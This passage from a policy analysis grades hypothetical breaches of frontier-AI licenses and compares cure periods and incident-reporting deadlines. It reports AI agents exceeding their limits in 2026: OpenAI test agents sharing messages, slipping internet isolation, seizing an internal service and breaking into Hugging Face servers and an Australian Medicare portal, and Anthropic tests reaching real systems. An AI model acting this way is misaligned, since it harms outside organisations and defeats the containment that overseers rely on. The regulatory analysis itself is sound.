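The first section's example of a former contractor whose account still works is harder to grade. Suppose the account stayed open for six weeks after the contract ended. If the contractor also needed a hardware key to reach the weights and had returned it, one safeguard still worked and the breach is technical. If a password was enough, the regulator needs the access logs. Complete logs showing no login would keep the grade low. If the developer kept only the last two weeks of logs, nobody can tell whether the account was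 used in the first four weeks, and the breach is material if the model is dangerous.

### The Hugging Face incident

No license applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident can be graded as if OpenAI had held one that required agents under test to stay isolated from the internet and from other companies' systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report give the company's account of the incident. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. By May 26, some had also reached the internet, although OpenAI had meant to block access. In late June, agents in a cybersecurity test gained control of the service. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes it knew about and resumed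 cybersecurity tests on July 7.

The agents were back on the internet the next day. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, looking for answers to their test.

The grade depends on the date, because OpenAI's staff knew more each time.

| Date in 2026 | What staff at OpenAI knew | Grade on that date |
|---|---|---|
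| Late May | One team had seen an agent use the message board and reach the internet | Hard to place |
| June 27 | On-call responders had traced an alert to a test whose agents used the service as a message board and a way into the network | Probably material |
| July 5 | Responders had found that agents had administrator-level control of the service | Material |
| July 20 | Investigators had linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in | Material, with harm to an outside company |

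In late May, it was still unclear how often this happened. A single agent finding a single gap in a training run could be a technical breach if staff closed the gap that week. By June 27, responders understood much more, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

By July 5 there was a strong case for grading the breach as material. To measure a highly capable model's hacking ability, OpenAI had left out the safeguards it applies to models it sells. Isolation was the main remaining protection, and agents had been getting around it for almost six weeks. Monitoring had raised alerts, but these could protect people only if someone stopped the test.

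In OpenAI's favor, it found the compromise itself, took the service offline the same day and told the service's maker about the flaw on July 6. OpenAI repaired the flaws but did not deal with the agents' habit of looking for new ones and sharing them, and a regulator might still reasonably have recorded the breach as corrected. OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not know the message board existed or understand its significance. Yet a team had seen it in May, and so had the responders of June 27. A license should therefore specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's, and on-call security staff are an obvious choice.

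The right response on July 7 would have been an interim restriction that kept cybersecurity tests stopped until OpenAI could explain how the agents had cooperated. Under the break-even rule, even a small daily chance of a break-in would have justified this restriction, because it would have imposed little burden. Suspending ChatGPT would have been a great loss to the public and would not have isolated any of the test agents.

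Willfulness is harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reads the technical report as an admission that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. That points to carelessness more than intent, but the evidence comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, which excludes the decisions of late May, June 27 and July 5. A licensing regulator would need its own access to the records of those weeks.

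The regulator would also need to check that the developer has fixed the breach. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work with that family of models. It then found another version still running and shut that down on July 29. A developer acting in good faith can evidently lose track of its own copies, so a statement that a model has been shut down should include a list of every copy.

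### Evaluation conditions

In a hypothetical technical breach, the license requires a developer to put 500 questions on biological weapons to each new model, and a computer fault stops the test after 480. The developer reports the gap and runs the last 20 questions the following week, before it releases the model, and the test result does not change.

The breach is material if the developer runs all 500 questions on a version that it has trained to refuse dangerous requests, counts each refusal as a wrong answer, and reports that the model has little knowledge of biological weapons. The refusals may hide extensive knowledge, and anyone who stole the weights could train the model to stop refusing. The regulator would be approving the release based on a false account of what the model can do, even though the developer ran every test on time.

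A breach is harder to grade when the developer tested only an older version of the model. Suppose a developer tests a model, trains it for three more weeks, and releases it without a second test, under a license that treats a score of 50 percent as dangerous. The extra training probably did not push the model past that threshold if the tested version scored 12 percent, but it could easily have done so if the score was 46 percent. The regulator can settle the matter by ordering a test of the released version. A result of 14 percent would make the breach technical. A result of 55 percent would make it material, whatever the developer believed, because people would already be using a dangerous model without the safeguards it needed.

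### A late model card and tests that reached real targets

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025. About three weeks later it published the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and the results of its safety tests. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. Critics found the card short on detail.

No license applied to Google, so this grade too is hypothetical. If the regulator already had the full test results on March 25, late publication would be a technical breach, because the regulator could still have stopped the release if the results were bad, even though outside researchers had to wait. If the regulator was waiting for the card like everyone else, the breach would be material, because the public used the model for three weeks before the regulator could judge it. Since the grade depends on what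 the regulator had on the day of release, a license should require developers to send results to the regulator before publishing them.

The label "experimental" would also matter, because it bears on when a report is due. The FRONTIER Act requires a report with each new model by the time the developer deploys it, but the U.S. House of Representatives bill defines "deploy" to exclude sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Google offered the experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers, who mostly wanted to use it rather than evaluate it. A developer could still argue that everyone who tries an experimental model is helping to evaluate it. Drafters could prevent that argument by limiting the exception to named testers. With each day counted separately, even a technical breach such as a three-week delay could cost the developer up to $21 million.

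The incidents that Anthropic found in its old transcripts and disclosed in July 2026 show the opposite failure. The company had run its tests but misconfigured some of them. Again, no license applied, so the grade is only hypothetical.

The breach would be material because a test of what a model can do to a computer system is acceptable only on a practice target, and this one affected outsiders who had not consented. It would probably not be willful, since a misconfiguration is normally a mistake. Anthropic also looked for the incidents and disclosed them, which should reduce any penalty. The grade could be lower if the records showed that a model had only opened pages the organization had published.

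An evaluation condition that only set dates for tests and reports would have covered Google's late model card but not Anthropic's error. Drafters therefore need to specify separately how developers must isolate their tests, and require them to check afterwards that the isolation held.

### Deployment limits

Suppose a developer may offer a powerful model only to organizations whose identity it has checked within the past year. If the developer renews its check on a university two weeks late and the university passes, this is a technical breach.

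If the same developer removes the filter that blocks help with biological weapons because the filter slows answers, the breach is material immediately. The developer has deliberately removed a safeguard the model needed, and it cannot recall an answer once a user has read it.

A software error is harder to grade. Suppose a license allows 10,000 approved users, and over one weekend an error lets in 30,000 more. The regulator would want to know who the new users were, whether the filters kept working for them, and whether the developer recorded their requests. If the filters worked and the records contain nothing alarming, the breach is technical despite the number of people let in. If the developer had relied on approving users instead of filtering requests, the error removed its only safeguard and the breach is material.

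### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated at launch as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety policy. At that level, the framework requires special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. On February 10, Fortune (2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and prohibits misleading statements about whether they do.

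OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards applied only to a model that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had tried to clarify this in the safety report published with the model. No public ruling on the allegation appears to have followed, and it remains unproven.

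There was no license here either. If the framework had been a license condition, the breach would be hard to grade, because the dispute is about what the condition required. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI released a model without the safeguards that its own policy prescribed for that level of danger, which would be a material breach rather than a technical one. On OpenAI's reading, there was no breach if the model lacked the autonomy in question.

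It would help a regulator choose to know how autonomous the model was and when OpenAI settled on its reading. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says that the model can take on long-running tasks involving research and tool use, which seems to favor the critics. But a programmer can also steer the model while it works, and a long task under supervision may not be what the framework means by autonomy. Tests for autonomy with a fixed pass mark would be better evidence than either description. Internal documents showing that OpenAI held its reading before the model's cybersecurity results came in would support its good faith, while a reading that first appeared afterward would suggest that the company had adjusted the rule to fit the model.

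The NRC's practice of dropping unclear issues would not help, because it covers only issues of low significance. A better rule would make the published text binding until the regulator agrees to a clarification, and require the developer to request one before the release. The FRONTIER Act is weaker because it would give a developer up to 30 days after significantly changing its framework to publish a justification. The developer could therefore relax a safeguard and release a model before explaining the change.

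### Reporting conditions

Suppose a license gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, and a complete report arrives after 80 because an employee sent it to the wrong address. The breach is technical because nobody needed the report to make a decision during those eight hours.

A developer commits a material breach if it learns on a Monday that someone has copied its model weights and doesn't tell the regulator until after the regulator has approved its next model on Friday. The breach is material because the regulator would almost certainly have postponed the approval had it known. It is also willful, but it would still be material if the developer had merely been disorganized.

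A report can also be on time but wrong. Suppose a developer reports within 72 hours that an intruder reached one server, then corrects the number to forty ten days later. If its engineers believed the first figure, and the report said the investigation was continuing, the developer did what a regulator should want. If they already suspected a larger intrusion and the report left that out, it misled the regulator. The regulator would base the grade on the engineers' messages from those three days.

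### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails that an Australian minister tabled in parliament on November 23. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review found no evidence of access to patient records.

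OpenAI found the intrusion during a review of billions of test and training runs that it began after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the event by August 12. On September 10 the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses to collect tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on September 19.

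OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the intrusion, which it had apparently not noticed for the first 54 days. The company attributed the remaining 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized both the delay and the choice of a public inbox. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

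No license applied, and Australia had no AI regulator to notify, so the grade is again hypothetical. The breach looks technical if judged by harm. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", and the agency rated it low. But as a breach of a reporting condition it would be material. Services Australia shut the portal within hours of confirming the flaw, and it would probably have done the same in August if OpenAI had written then. The delay left the flaw open to anyone else who found it for about four more weeks. An AI regulator would also have learned that the Hugging Face break-in was not the only one, which could have changed its view of whether OpenAI was ready to resume testing.

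OpenAI had good reason to spend a few days checking, because a company that reviews billions of runs will find many suspicious events that turn out to be nothing, and agencies could not cope with a notice about each. That does not explain waiting four weeks, since OpenAI could have said in a first notice that the facts were still uncertain. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer amend its report later, and would initially require little more than the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, and whether it involved a model in internal use.

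A suitable sanction would be a fine and an order to set up a proper notification procedure. Suspending OpenAI's models in September would not have protected the portal, which was already offline.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in much faster. It linked its agents to the break-in on July 20, told the company the same day, and published a statement the next day, which it updated on July 29 and August 26 (OpenAI, 2026). But Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16 and was already looking for the attacker, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knew that an agent had been in the Medicare portal. A deadline matters most when only the developer knows about an incident, and a regulator should treat a long silence in such a case more severely than a late report about a public event.

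### Comparing the deadlines

The table compares three sets of rules. The last two columns apply each deadline to the incidents above, counting from July 5 for Hugging Face, when OpenAI found that agents controlled its internal service, and from August 12 for Medicare.

| Rule | Clock starts when the developer | Deadline | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Has facts that support a reasonable belief in an incident | 72 hours | July 8 | August 15 |
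| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | Becomes aware that its model was involved | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | July 10 | August 17 |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Discovers the incident | 15 days | July 20 | August 27 |

California's law, the FRONTIER Act and the EU code all set shorter reporting deadlines for the worst cases. The first two give a developer 24 hours to alert the authorities to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and ten days after a death. Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to report incidents. A developer covered by several of these laws has to plan for the shortest deadline.

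The length of the reporting deadline could have made a difference in July. The intrusion into Hugging Face's servers began on July 11. A report due on July 8 or 10 would have given a regulator a narrow chance to question the restart of testing, while one due on July 20 would have come a week after the intrusion ended.

The definition of an incident matters even more. Under California's law, a loss of control or a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so neither case would have qualified on that ground. The FRONTIER Act has no such limit, but it does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued on July 5 that its agents were still inside its own network and back under its control. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which describes the Hugging Face incident well and the Medicare one less clearly. It is also uncertain how far the code's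 duties extend to an unreleased model that breaks into a website outside Europe.

All three clocks depend on what the developer knows, so a developer that never examines its old test records will never be late in reporting an incident. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because another incident had led it to look. A license should therefore require developers to review test records within a set time, perhaps 14 days. Under that condition, letting the Medicare intrusion go unnoticed for 54 days would itself be a breach.

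Who receives an incident report also matters. The FRONTIER Act would send reports to the Commerce Department, which would have told Services Australia to close its portal only if someone at the department had thought to do so. A license should also require the developer to notify the affected organization through a contact who is on duty, and the license should name the regulator's contact.

Australia is now working on its own reporting rule. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reported the plan on November 10, when the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the Medicare case. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review only asks officials to consider reporting deadlines, and creates no duty and sets no start date. Head Topics'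 *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. That protection would give developers a reason to report early, provided it does not cover the dangerous act itself.

### When lateness is material

A late report is material if someone would probably have used it during the delay. The regulator can test this by listing what happened between the deadline and the report's arrival. Suppose a report on stolen weights was due on Thursday at 9 a.m. and came on Friday at 5 p.m., 32 hours late. If the regulator approved the developer's next model on Thursday afternoon, the delay is material. If nothing in those 32 hours depended on the report, the delay is technical. The list should include both the regulator's decisions and the victim's, such as closing a portal or changing passwords.

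A developer will usually say that nobody would have acted on an earlier report, and this is difficult to disprove after the fact. The license could therefore presume that a report more than, say, ten days late is a material breach unless the developer shows that the delay affected nobody. If any of the three deadlines had applied, the Medicare notice would have been at least 14 days late. Knowingly withholding a report should count as material regardless of the delay's length or effect, because the developer has then decided for the regulator what the regulator needs to know.

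### The grades together

In the rows for real events, the grade assumes a license that did not exist.

| Condition | Example | Grade | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Access review nine days late | Technical | Nobody had access who should not have |
| Security | Stolen laptop with unencrypted weights | Material | The developer cannot recover the copy |
| Security | Former contractor's account open for six weeks | Hard to place | Whether a second safeguard or complete logs exist |
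| Security | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, from July 5, 2026 | Material | Isolation had failed for weeks in a test without the usual safeguards |
| Evaluation | 480 of 500 questions run on time | Technical | The rest changed nothing and came before release |
| Evaluation | Refusals counted as inability | Material | The regulator approved the release on a false result |
| Evaluation | Test on a version three weeks older | Hard to place | The released version's score |
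| Evaluation | Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card, 2025 | Technical or material | Whether the regulator had the results at release |
| Evaluation | Anthropic's misconfigured tests, disclosed July 2026 | Material | Models reached the systems of real organizations |
| Deployment | Identity check two weeks late | Technical | The customer passed |
| Deployment | Filter against biological weapons removed | Material | A dangerous model lost a safeguard it needed |
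| Deployment | 30,000 extra users over a weekend | Hard to place | Whether the filters still worked |
| Deployment | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 (allegation) | Hard to place | What the framework required on the day of release |
| Reporting | Complete report eight hours late | Technical | Nobody had a decision to make |
| Reporting | Theft of weights withheld until an approval | Material | The regulator would have postponed the approval |
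| Reporting | First report on time but too low | Hard to place | What the engineers believed when they sent it |
| Reporting | OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal, September 2026 | Material | The agency would have closed the portal about four weeks sooner |

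## Giving notice and setting a period for correction

Once a regulator has graded a breach, it has to tell the license holder and decide how long the holder has to correct it. Congress set a default for federal agencies in 1946, now in section 558(c) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. Before an agency can withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a license, it must send the holder written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify the action. It must also give the holder an "opportunity to demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements". Both steps have to come before the agency opens proceedings, so a later hearing cannot replace them.

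The agency can skip both the notice and the correction period if the breach was willful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. An emergency suspension normally relies on the second exception.

A federal AI license would fall under this rule because Congress defined "license" to include almost any form of official permission. State agencies follow their own states' procedural laws.

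### What the default leaves open

The words "demonstrate or achieve" give the holder two ways to keep its license. A developer accused of missing its March test can show that it ran the test and misfiled the results, or it can run the test now. A notice that only orders a repair omits the chance to show past compliance, and may lead to a dispute over facts that a single document could have settled.

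Section 558(c) does not set the number of days a developer has to correct a breach. It also does not cover fines, so a developer that corrects a breach in time keeps its license but may still owe a penalty for the days before the correction. The drafter has to decide who checks the correction.

The scope of the exception for willful breaches is unclear. Some federal appeals courts have treated careless disregard of a requirement as willful, while others have required something close to a deliberate act. An AI licensing statute could resolve this by defining "willful."

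Section 558(c) also provides that if a holder applies for renewal on time, a license for a continuing activity does not expire until the agency has decided on the application. A regulator therefore cannot avoid giving notice by waiting for a one-year license to run out.

### Contents of the notice

Section 558(c) requires only that a notice state the facts. A useful notice also names the license condition at issue, gives the grade of the breach and the reasons for it, sets a deadline, and tells the holder how to contest any of this. The best template among current proposals is the emergency powers section of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill. An emergency order would have to identify the models it covers and describe the dangerous acts or circumstances "with reasonable particularity". It would also have to include a timeline for compliance, the criteria for lifting the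 order and, if correction could remove the danger, a description of that correction. A notice of an ordinary breach could contain the same items.

A notice should be specific because the license holder will correct what it describes. If it cites "inadequate access controls", the holder can respond with a new policy document. The holder has much less room to do that if the notice states that 14 accounts belonging to people who had left the company could still open the weight store on August 3, and that the license requires such accounts to be removed within 24 hours.

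A notice can also be too narrow. The developer in this example could delete the 14 accounts in a minute without fixing the process that missed them. The notice should require the holder to find the cause, without dictating the remedy. OpenAI's repairs before the Hugging Face break-in show that a repair may achieve little if it addresses only the symptom.

The license holder's reply also needs a fixed form. The NRC has traditionally asked a license holder that receives a notice of violation to state the corrective steps it has taken and their results, the steps it has yet to take, and the date it will be in full compliance. The regulator needs that date to tell later whether the holder missed it.

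### Existing and proposed cure periods

Texas has the longest cure period in the comparison below. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as inciting self-harm or discriminating unlawfully, though it is not a frontier law. The state attorney general must send a notice that identifies the provisions at issue and wait 60 days before suing. The attorney general cannot sue if, within that time, the company cures the violation, states in writing that it has done so, supplies supporting documents and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat.

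This cure right is an odd fit for the Texas law, because most of the law's prohibitions depend on intent. A company can be in violation largely because it meant to do harm and still get a chance to correct the violation, while section 558(c) denies that chance to a license holder whose breach was willful.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, from 2025, would give developers a "30-day right to cure". The two-page outline does not specify when the 30 days begin, who confirms the cure, or whether a cure cancels the penalty. The attorney general could seek penalties only for material violations, so in practice the right would protect companies only when a violation is material. If correction is meant for technical breaches, the right would cover the wrong violations. The proposal would also ban intentionally false statements about compliance, but it does not exclude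 them from the cure right. A company could argue that it may lie and then correct the lie after receiving notice.

Anthropic wrote that outline for a transparency law, not a license, and its position has since changed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a later outline for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on November 30. It would let the government block models that fail independent safety testing, and would require companies to meet thresholds before they advance their models further.

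The European Union's AI Act sets a time limit for correcting systems that present a risk, mainly "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants. If a national authority finds that such a system does not comply, it orders the company to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if other EU product law requires it. If the company does not act adequately in time, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the system. The Act sets no such limit for the general-purpose models that a frontier license would cover. The European Commission can ask a provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk or to withdraw the model, and may first open a "structured dialogue".

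| Rule | Time to correct | Clock starts | Effect of correcting in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 558(c) (in force) | Not specified | Written notice | No suspension for that breach, but fines remain possible |
| Texas AI law (in force) | 60 days | Attorney general's notice | No lawsuit |
| Anthropic's outline (2025 proposal) | 30 days | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | At most 15 working days | Authority's order | No provisional ban, but fines remain possible |
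| FRONTIER Act, auditor's findings (pending) | 14 days for a plan, none for the repair | Receipt of the auditor's report | No effect on penalties |

The frontier AI laws that states have enacted seem to have no cure period. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty for a violation without first allowing time to correct it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares these laws and Illinois's SB 315 with an earlier federal draft. It lists fines of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois, but mentions no cure right in any of the three states. The comparison is short and could have left one out, so the point is less certain for Illinois.

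Where a statute sets no cure period, an attorney general can still write to a developer before suing and ask it to correct the breach, but the developer cannot insist on that opportunity.

### The FRONTIER Act's deadlines

The FRONTIER Act would also give developers no right to correct a violation before facing ordinary penalties. Before suing a developer, a state attorney general would normally have to notify the federal Attorney General and the Commerce Department, but nobody would have to warn the developer.

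The bill does set deadlines for the steps after a licensed auditor assesses a "very large" developer. At least every six months, the auditor would report to the government and the developer at the same time, listing any weaknesses it found and the corrective actions it recommends. The developer would then have 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do, and the auditor would have 7 days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer would have to send the government a summary of the findings together with that opinion. If the developer and the auditor each used all their time, the opinion would arrive on day 21, leaving the developer nine days to finish its summary.

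A faster version would apply when the auditor decides that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, for example because a model has developed a new ability. The auditor would have 7 days to report this and would have to assess whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe. The developer would then have 7 days to produce a plan, and the auditor another 7 to give its opinion. The developer would have to respond to the government within 21 days of the report.

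None of these deadlines applies to the repair itself. A developer could meet the deadline by writing on day 14 that it intends to move its model weights to isolated hardware next year. If the auditor judged the plan inadequate, the developer would have to pass that opinion on to the government, but the sequence would not require it to write a better plan. A late plan could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but a late repair would carry no penalty of its own.

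The government could apply pressure indirectly. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time to check whether the developer had carried out the corrections, and the developer would face a penalty for a material misrepresentation in its report. If the developer had written the correction into its published safety framework, failing to carry it out would also breach its duty to comply with that framework. A license could close the gap more simply by requiring a completion date in the plan and making that date binding once the regulator accepts it.

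The separate yearly compliance audit of all "large" developers would have even less follow-up. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days but would have no duty to respond to the recommendations. All of these deadlines come from the July text and could change in Trahan's rewrite, which she outlined on November 19, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### When the clock starts and how long it runs

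A correction period that starts with the notice is easy to apply because both sides know the date. But a developer can learn of a breach long before the regulator does. Suppose its engineers find an open account on March 1, tell nobody, and receive a notice on April 10. If the period is 30 days, the account can stay open until May 10, 70 days after the engineers found it.

If the correction period started on March 1 instead, it would have ended on March 31, before the regulator knew about the problem, and the company would have lost its chance to correct it. That is fair if the company knew about the problem and did nothing. But the regulator would have to prove what the engineers knew, and a company might avoid looking for problems so that the period would not start.

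A drafter can combine the two by ending the period 30 days after notice or 45 days after the holder learned of the breach, whichever comes first. In the example, the deadline would be April 15, five days after the notice. A holder that reports its own breach on the first day would get the full 30 days, but after 15 days of silence, each further day would shorten the period by a day.

The length of the correction period should depend on how long the repair takes. A developer can close an open server in an hour and run a missed test in a week or two. It may need a month to rebuild the process that removes departing staff's access, and several months to install new hardware. Under the break-even rule, the danger in the meantime is a poor reason to lengthen or shorten the period. The regulator can address that danger with an interim restriction instead.

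A single correction period would therefore not suit every breach. Sixty days is far too long to secure an open server, but 15 working days may not be enough to install new hardware. A license could state a default of 30 days and let the regulator set a different period in the notice, with reasons.

Some repairs will run late for good reasons, such as a supplier's delay. A license could allow one extension if the holder asks before the deadline, explains the cause and names a new date. The restriction should stay in place throughout, which makes it safer for the regulator to allow more time. In the earlier example of the exposed weights, a 30-day extension would cost the public an expected $150 million without the restriction and $30 million with it, using the best guess for the daily risk.

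### Restrictions during the cure period

An American court might treat an interim ban on deploying one model as suspending part of a license, because Congress defined a license as the whole or a part of a permission. Section 558(c) would then entitle the holder to notice and a chance to comply before the ban. An order to move the weights to an isolated network looks more like a modification, which section 558(c) does not mention.

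Drafters can avoid that argument by writing the restriction into the license, so that a holder with overdue tests automatically may not deploy the untested model, or by expressly giving the regulator the power in the statute. A general power to "take appropriate measures" might not be enough, because under section 559 of Title 5 a later statute displaces the default only if it does so expressly.

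A restriction also gives the license holder a reason to finish correcting the breach, as the cap on Wells Fargo's growth did. A developer could probably bear a ban on starting new training runs during a 30-day cure period. Amodei wrote on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Anthropic chose when to delay, and a developer that had already reserved a computing cluster for a certain date would lose more.

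### Who verifies the correction

Under the Texas law, the company states that it has cured the violation and encloses its evidence. This procedure takes little time or money. It works if the regulator can check the claim from outside, for example by visiting a website, but works badly if only the company has access to the facts.

The FRONTIER Act relies on the licensed auditor, who has access to the developer's systems and staff. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which is a reason to doubt that the auditor will be strict. But the auditor could lose its license for failing to report a weakness, so it has reason to put every doubt in writing. Lawsuits would be a weaker threat, because the bill protects licensed auditors from nearly all suits over a catastrophe.

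A more practical problem is that the auditor's opinion would come too early. It would come a week after the developer's plan and cover actions the developer "intends to take", so the auditor could judge only the plan. Someone also has to check the completed work. For an AI license, the auditor could run a test that would have failed before the repair, and the regulator could inspect a sample of the auditor's results, as NRC inspectors do with operators' own records.

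The regulator also needs a deadline, because a license holder that has finished its repair should not wait months under a restriction for confirmation. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary 14 days to decide on a developer's request to lift an emergency order. The same limit would suit a regulator's decision on whether a breach has been corrected.

### Breaches that no repair can undo

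A developer whose weights are stolen can fix the security flaw, but it cannot get the weights back. Under California's privacy law, people whose data a company has exposed can sue for fixed damages, which the company can avoid by curing the breach within 30 days. Since 2023 the law has stated that improving security after a breach does not cure it. An AI license could use almost the same wording for stolen or published weights.

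A false statement to the regulator also cannot be cured once the regulator has relied on it. The developer can correct the text, but an approval based on the old text has already let people use the model. Still, not every wrong statement should be treated as incurable, because reports written within 72 hours will contain errors. For model reports, the FRONTIER Act would sensibly penalize only knowing falsehoods and exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest mistake would therefore not be a violation and would need no cure period.

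Other breaches can be partly cured. Filing a late report doesn't undo the delay, but it is a full remedy in practice if nobody needed the report in the meantime. A developer that missed a test in March can make up for it later if it saved a copy of the model from that month, but if it deleted the copy, nobody can find out what the model could do then.

Under the Texas law, a court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it finds curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it finds uncurable. These sums are trivial for a frontier developer, but the minimum for an uncurable violation is eight times that for a curable one.

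A notice still has work to do when cure is impossible. After a theft of weights, it can require the developer to:

- preserve all logs and list every copy of the model, including those at partners and cloud providers
- close the route the thief used and search for others like it
- reassess the model's dangers on the assumption that someone will remove its safeguards
- warn those whom the stolen model most endangers, such as the makers of software it can attack

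When a developer has made a false statement, the notice can require it to send a corrected version to everyone who received the original. The notice can also order an independent check of the developer's other statements from the same period and pause any approval that relied on the false statement. The license should call these steps "corrective action" rather than "cure", or the developer will argue that completing them has cured the breach.

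### Evidence from state privacy laws

No one has tested a cure period on frontier AI, so the closest evidence comes from American privacy laws. California's original privacy law gave a business 30 days after notice to fix a violation and avoid a penalty. In July 2021, a year after enforcement began, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that 75 percent of the businesses that received notices had acted to comply within the 30 days. The rest were still within the 30 days or under investigation, so the final share may have been higher.

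Voters had already abolished this right in November 2020, through a ballot measure that took effect in 2023. The state's privacy regulators can still give a business time to correct a violation, and may consider whether the business meant to break the law and whether it had started to fix the problem before they contacted it. Under the old rule, the cosmetics retailer Sephora did not fix its violations within the 30-day cure period and paid $1.2 million in August 2022.

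In May 2025 the clothing retailer Todd Snyder agreed to pay about $345,000, partly because a badly configured tool on its website had failed to process customers' privacy requests for 40 days. Under the old law, the company could have avoided paying anything for this small fault by repairing the tool within 30 days of a notice. The case also shows that an unmonitored fault can go unnoticed for longer than a cure period.

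Connecticut gave companies 60 days to correct violations when its privacy law took effect in July 2023. In a report to legislators the following February, the attorney general's office said it had sent more than a dozen notices of violation, many about defective privacy policies, and that companies had made changes in response. The best-documented failure to correct involved TicketNetwork, a ticket marketplace. The office sent it a notice in November 2023 about a privacy policy that was largely unreadable and request tools that did not work. According to the office, the company repeatedly claimed to have fixed the problems when it had not. It settled for $85,000 in July 2025, about 20 months after the notice.

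Connecticut's cure right ended on December 31, 2024. The attorney general now decides case by case whether to allow a cure, and the statute lists what to consider, including the number of violations, the size and complexity of the company, the likelihood of injury to the public, and whether a human or technical error probably caused the violation. An AI regulator could use most of this list unchanged.

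These results show that many companies will fix a defect quickly if an official points it out. They do not show that the cure right was the reason, because nobody sent comparable notices without a right to cure. They also cover only companies that the offices had contacted, so the 75 percent excludes businesses that ignored the law and never received a letter. A simple comparison of the years before and after would not work either, because California changed too much else at the same time, including creating a new enforcement agency.

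The difference in subject matter matters more. Most of these notices concerned privacy policies and opt-out tools, which officials can inspect from outside the company, but they cannot detect a missed evaluation or unsecured model weights that way. A privacy law also covers thousands of businesses, while there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI regulator has less need to settle cases in bulk.

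### A free first violation or a faster repair

Critics argue that a right to cure makes the first violation free. In the earlier example, a developer saves $5 million by skipping a test and has a one-in-four chance of being caught. If it can cure without penalty, the worst outcome is that it runs the test late and pays the $5 million after all. Skipping the test therefore has an expected cost of $1.25 million, compared with $5 million for complying from the start.

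To remove this advantage, some penalty has to survive the correction. If *F* is that penalty in millions of dollars, skipping the test stops paying when:

(5 + *F*) ÷ 4 ≥ 5, so *F* ≥ 15

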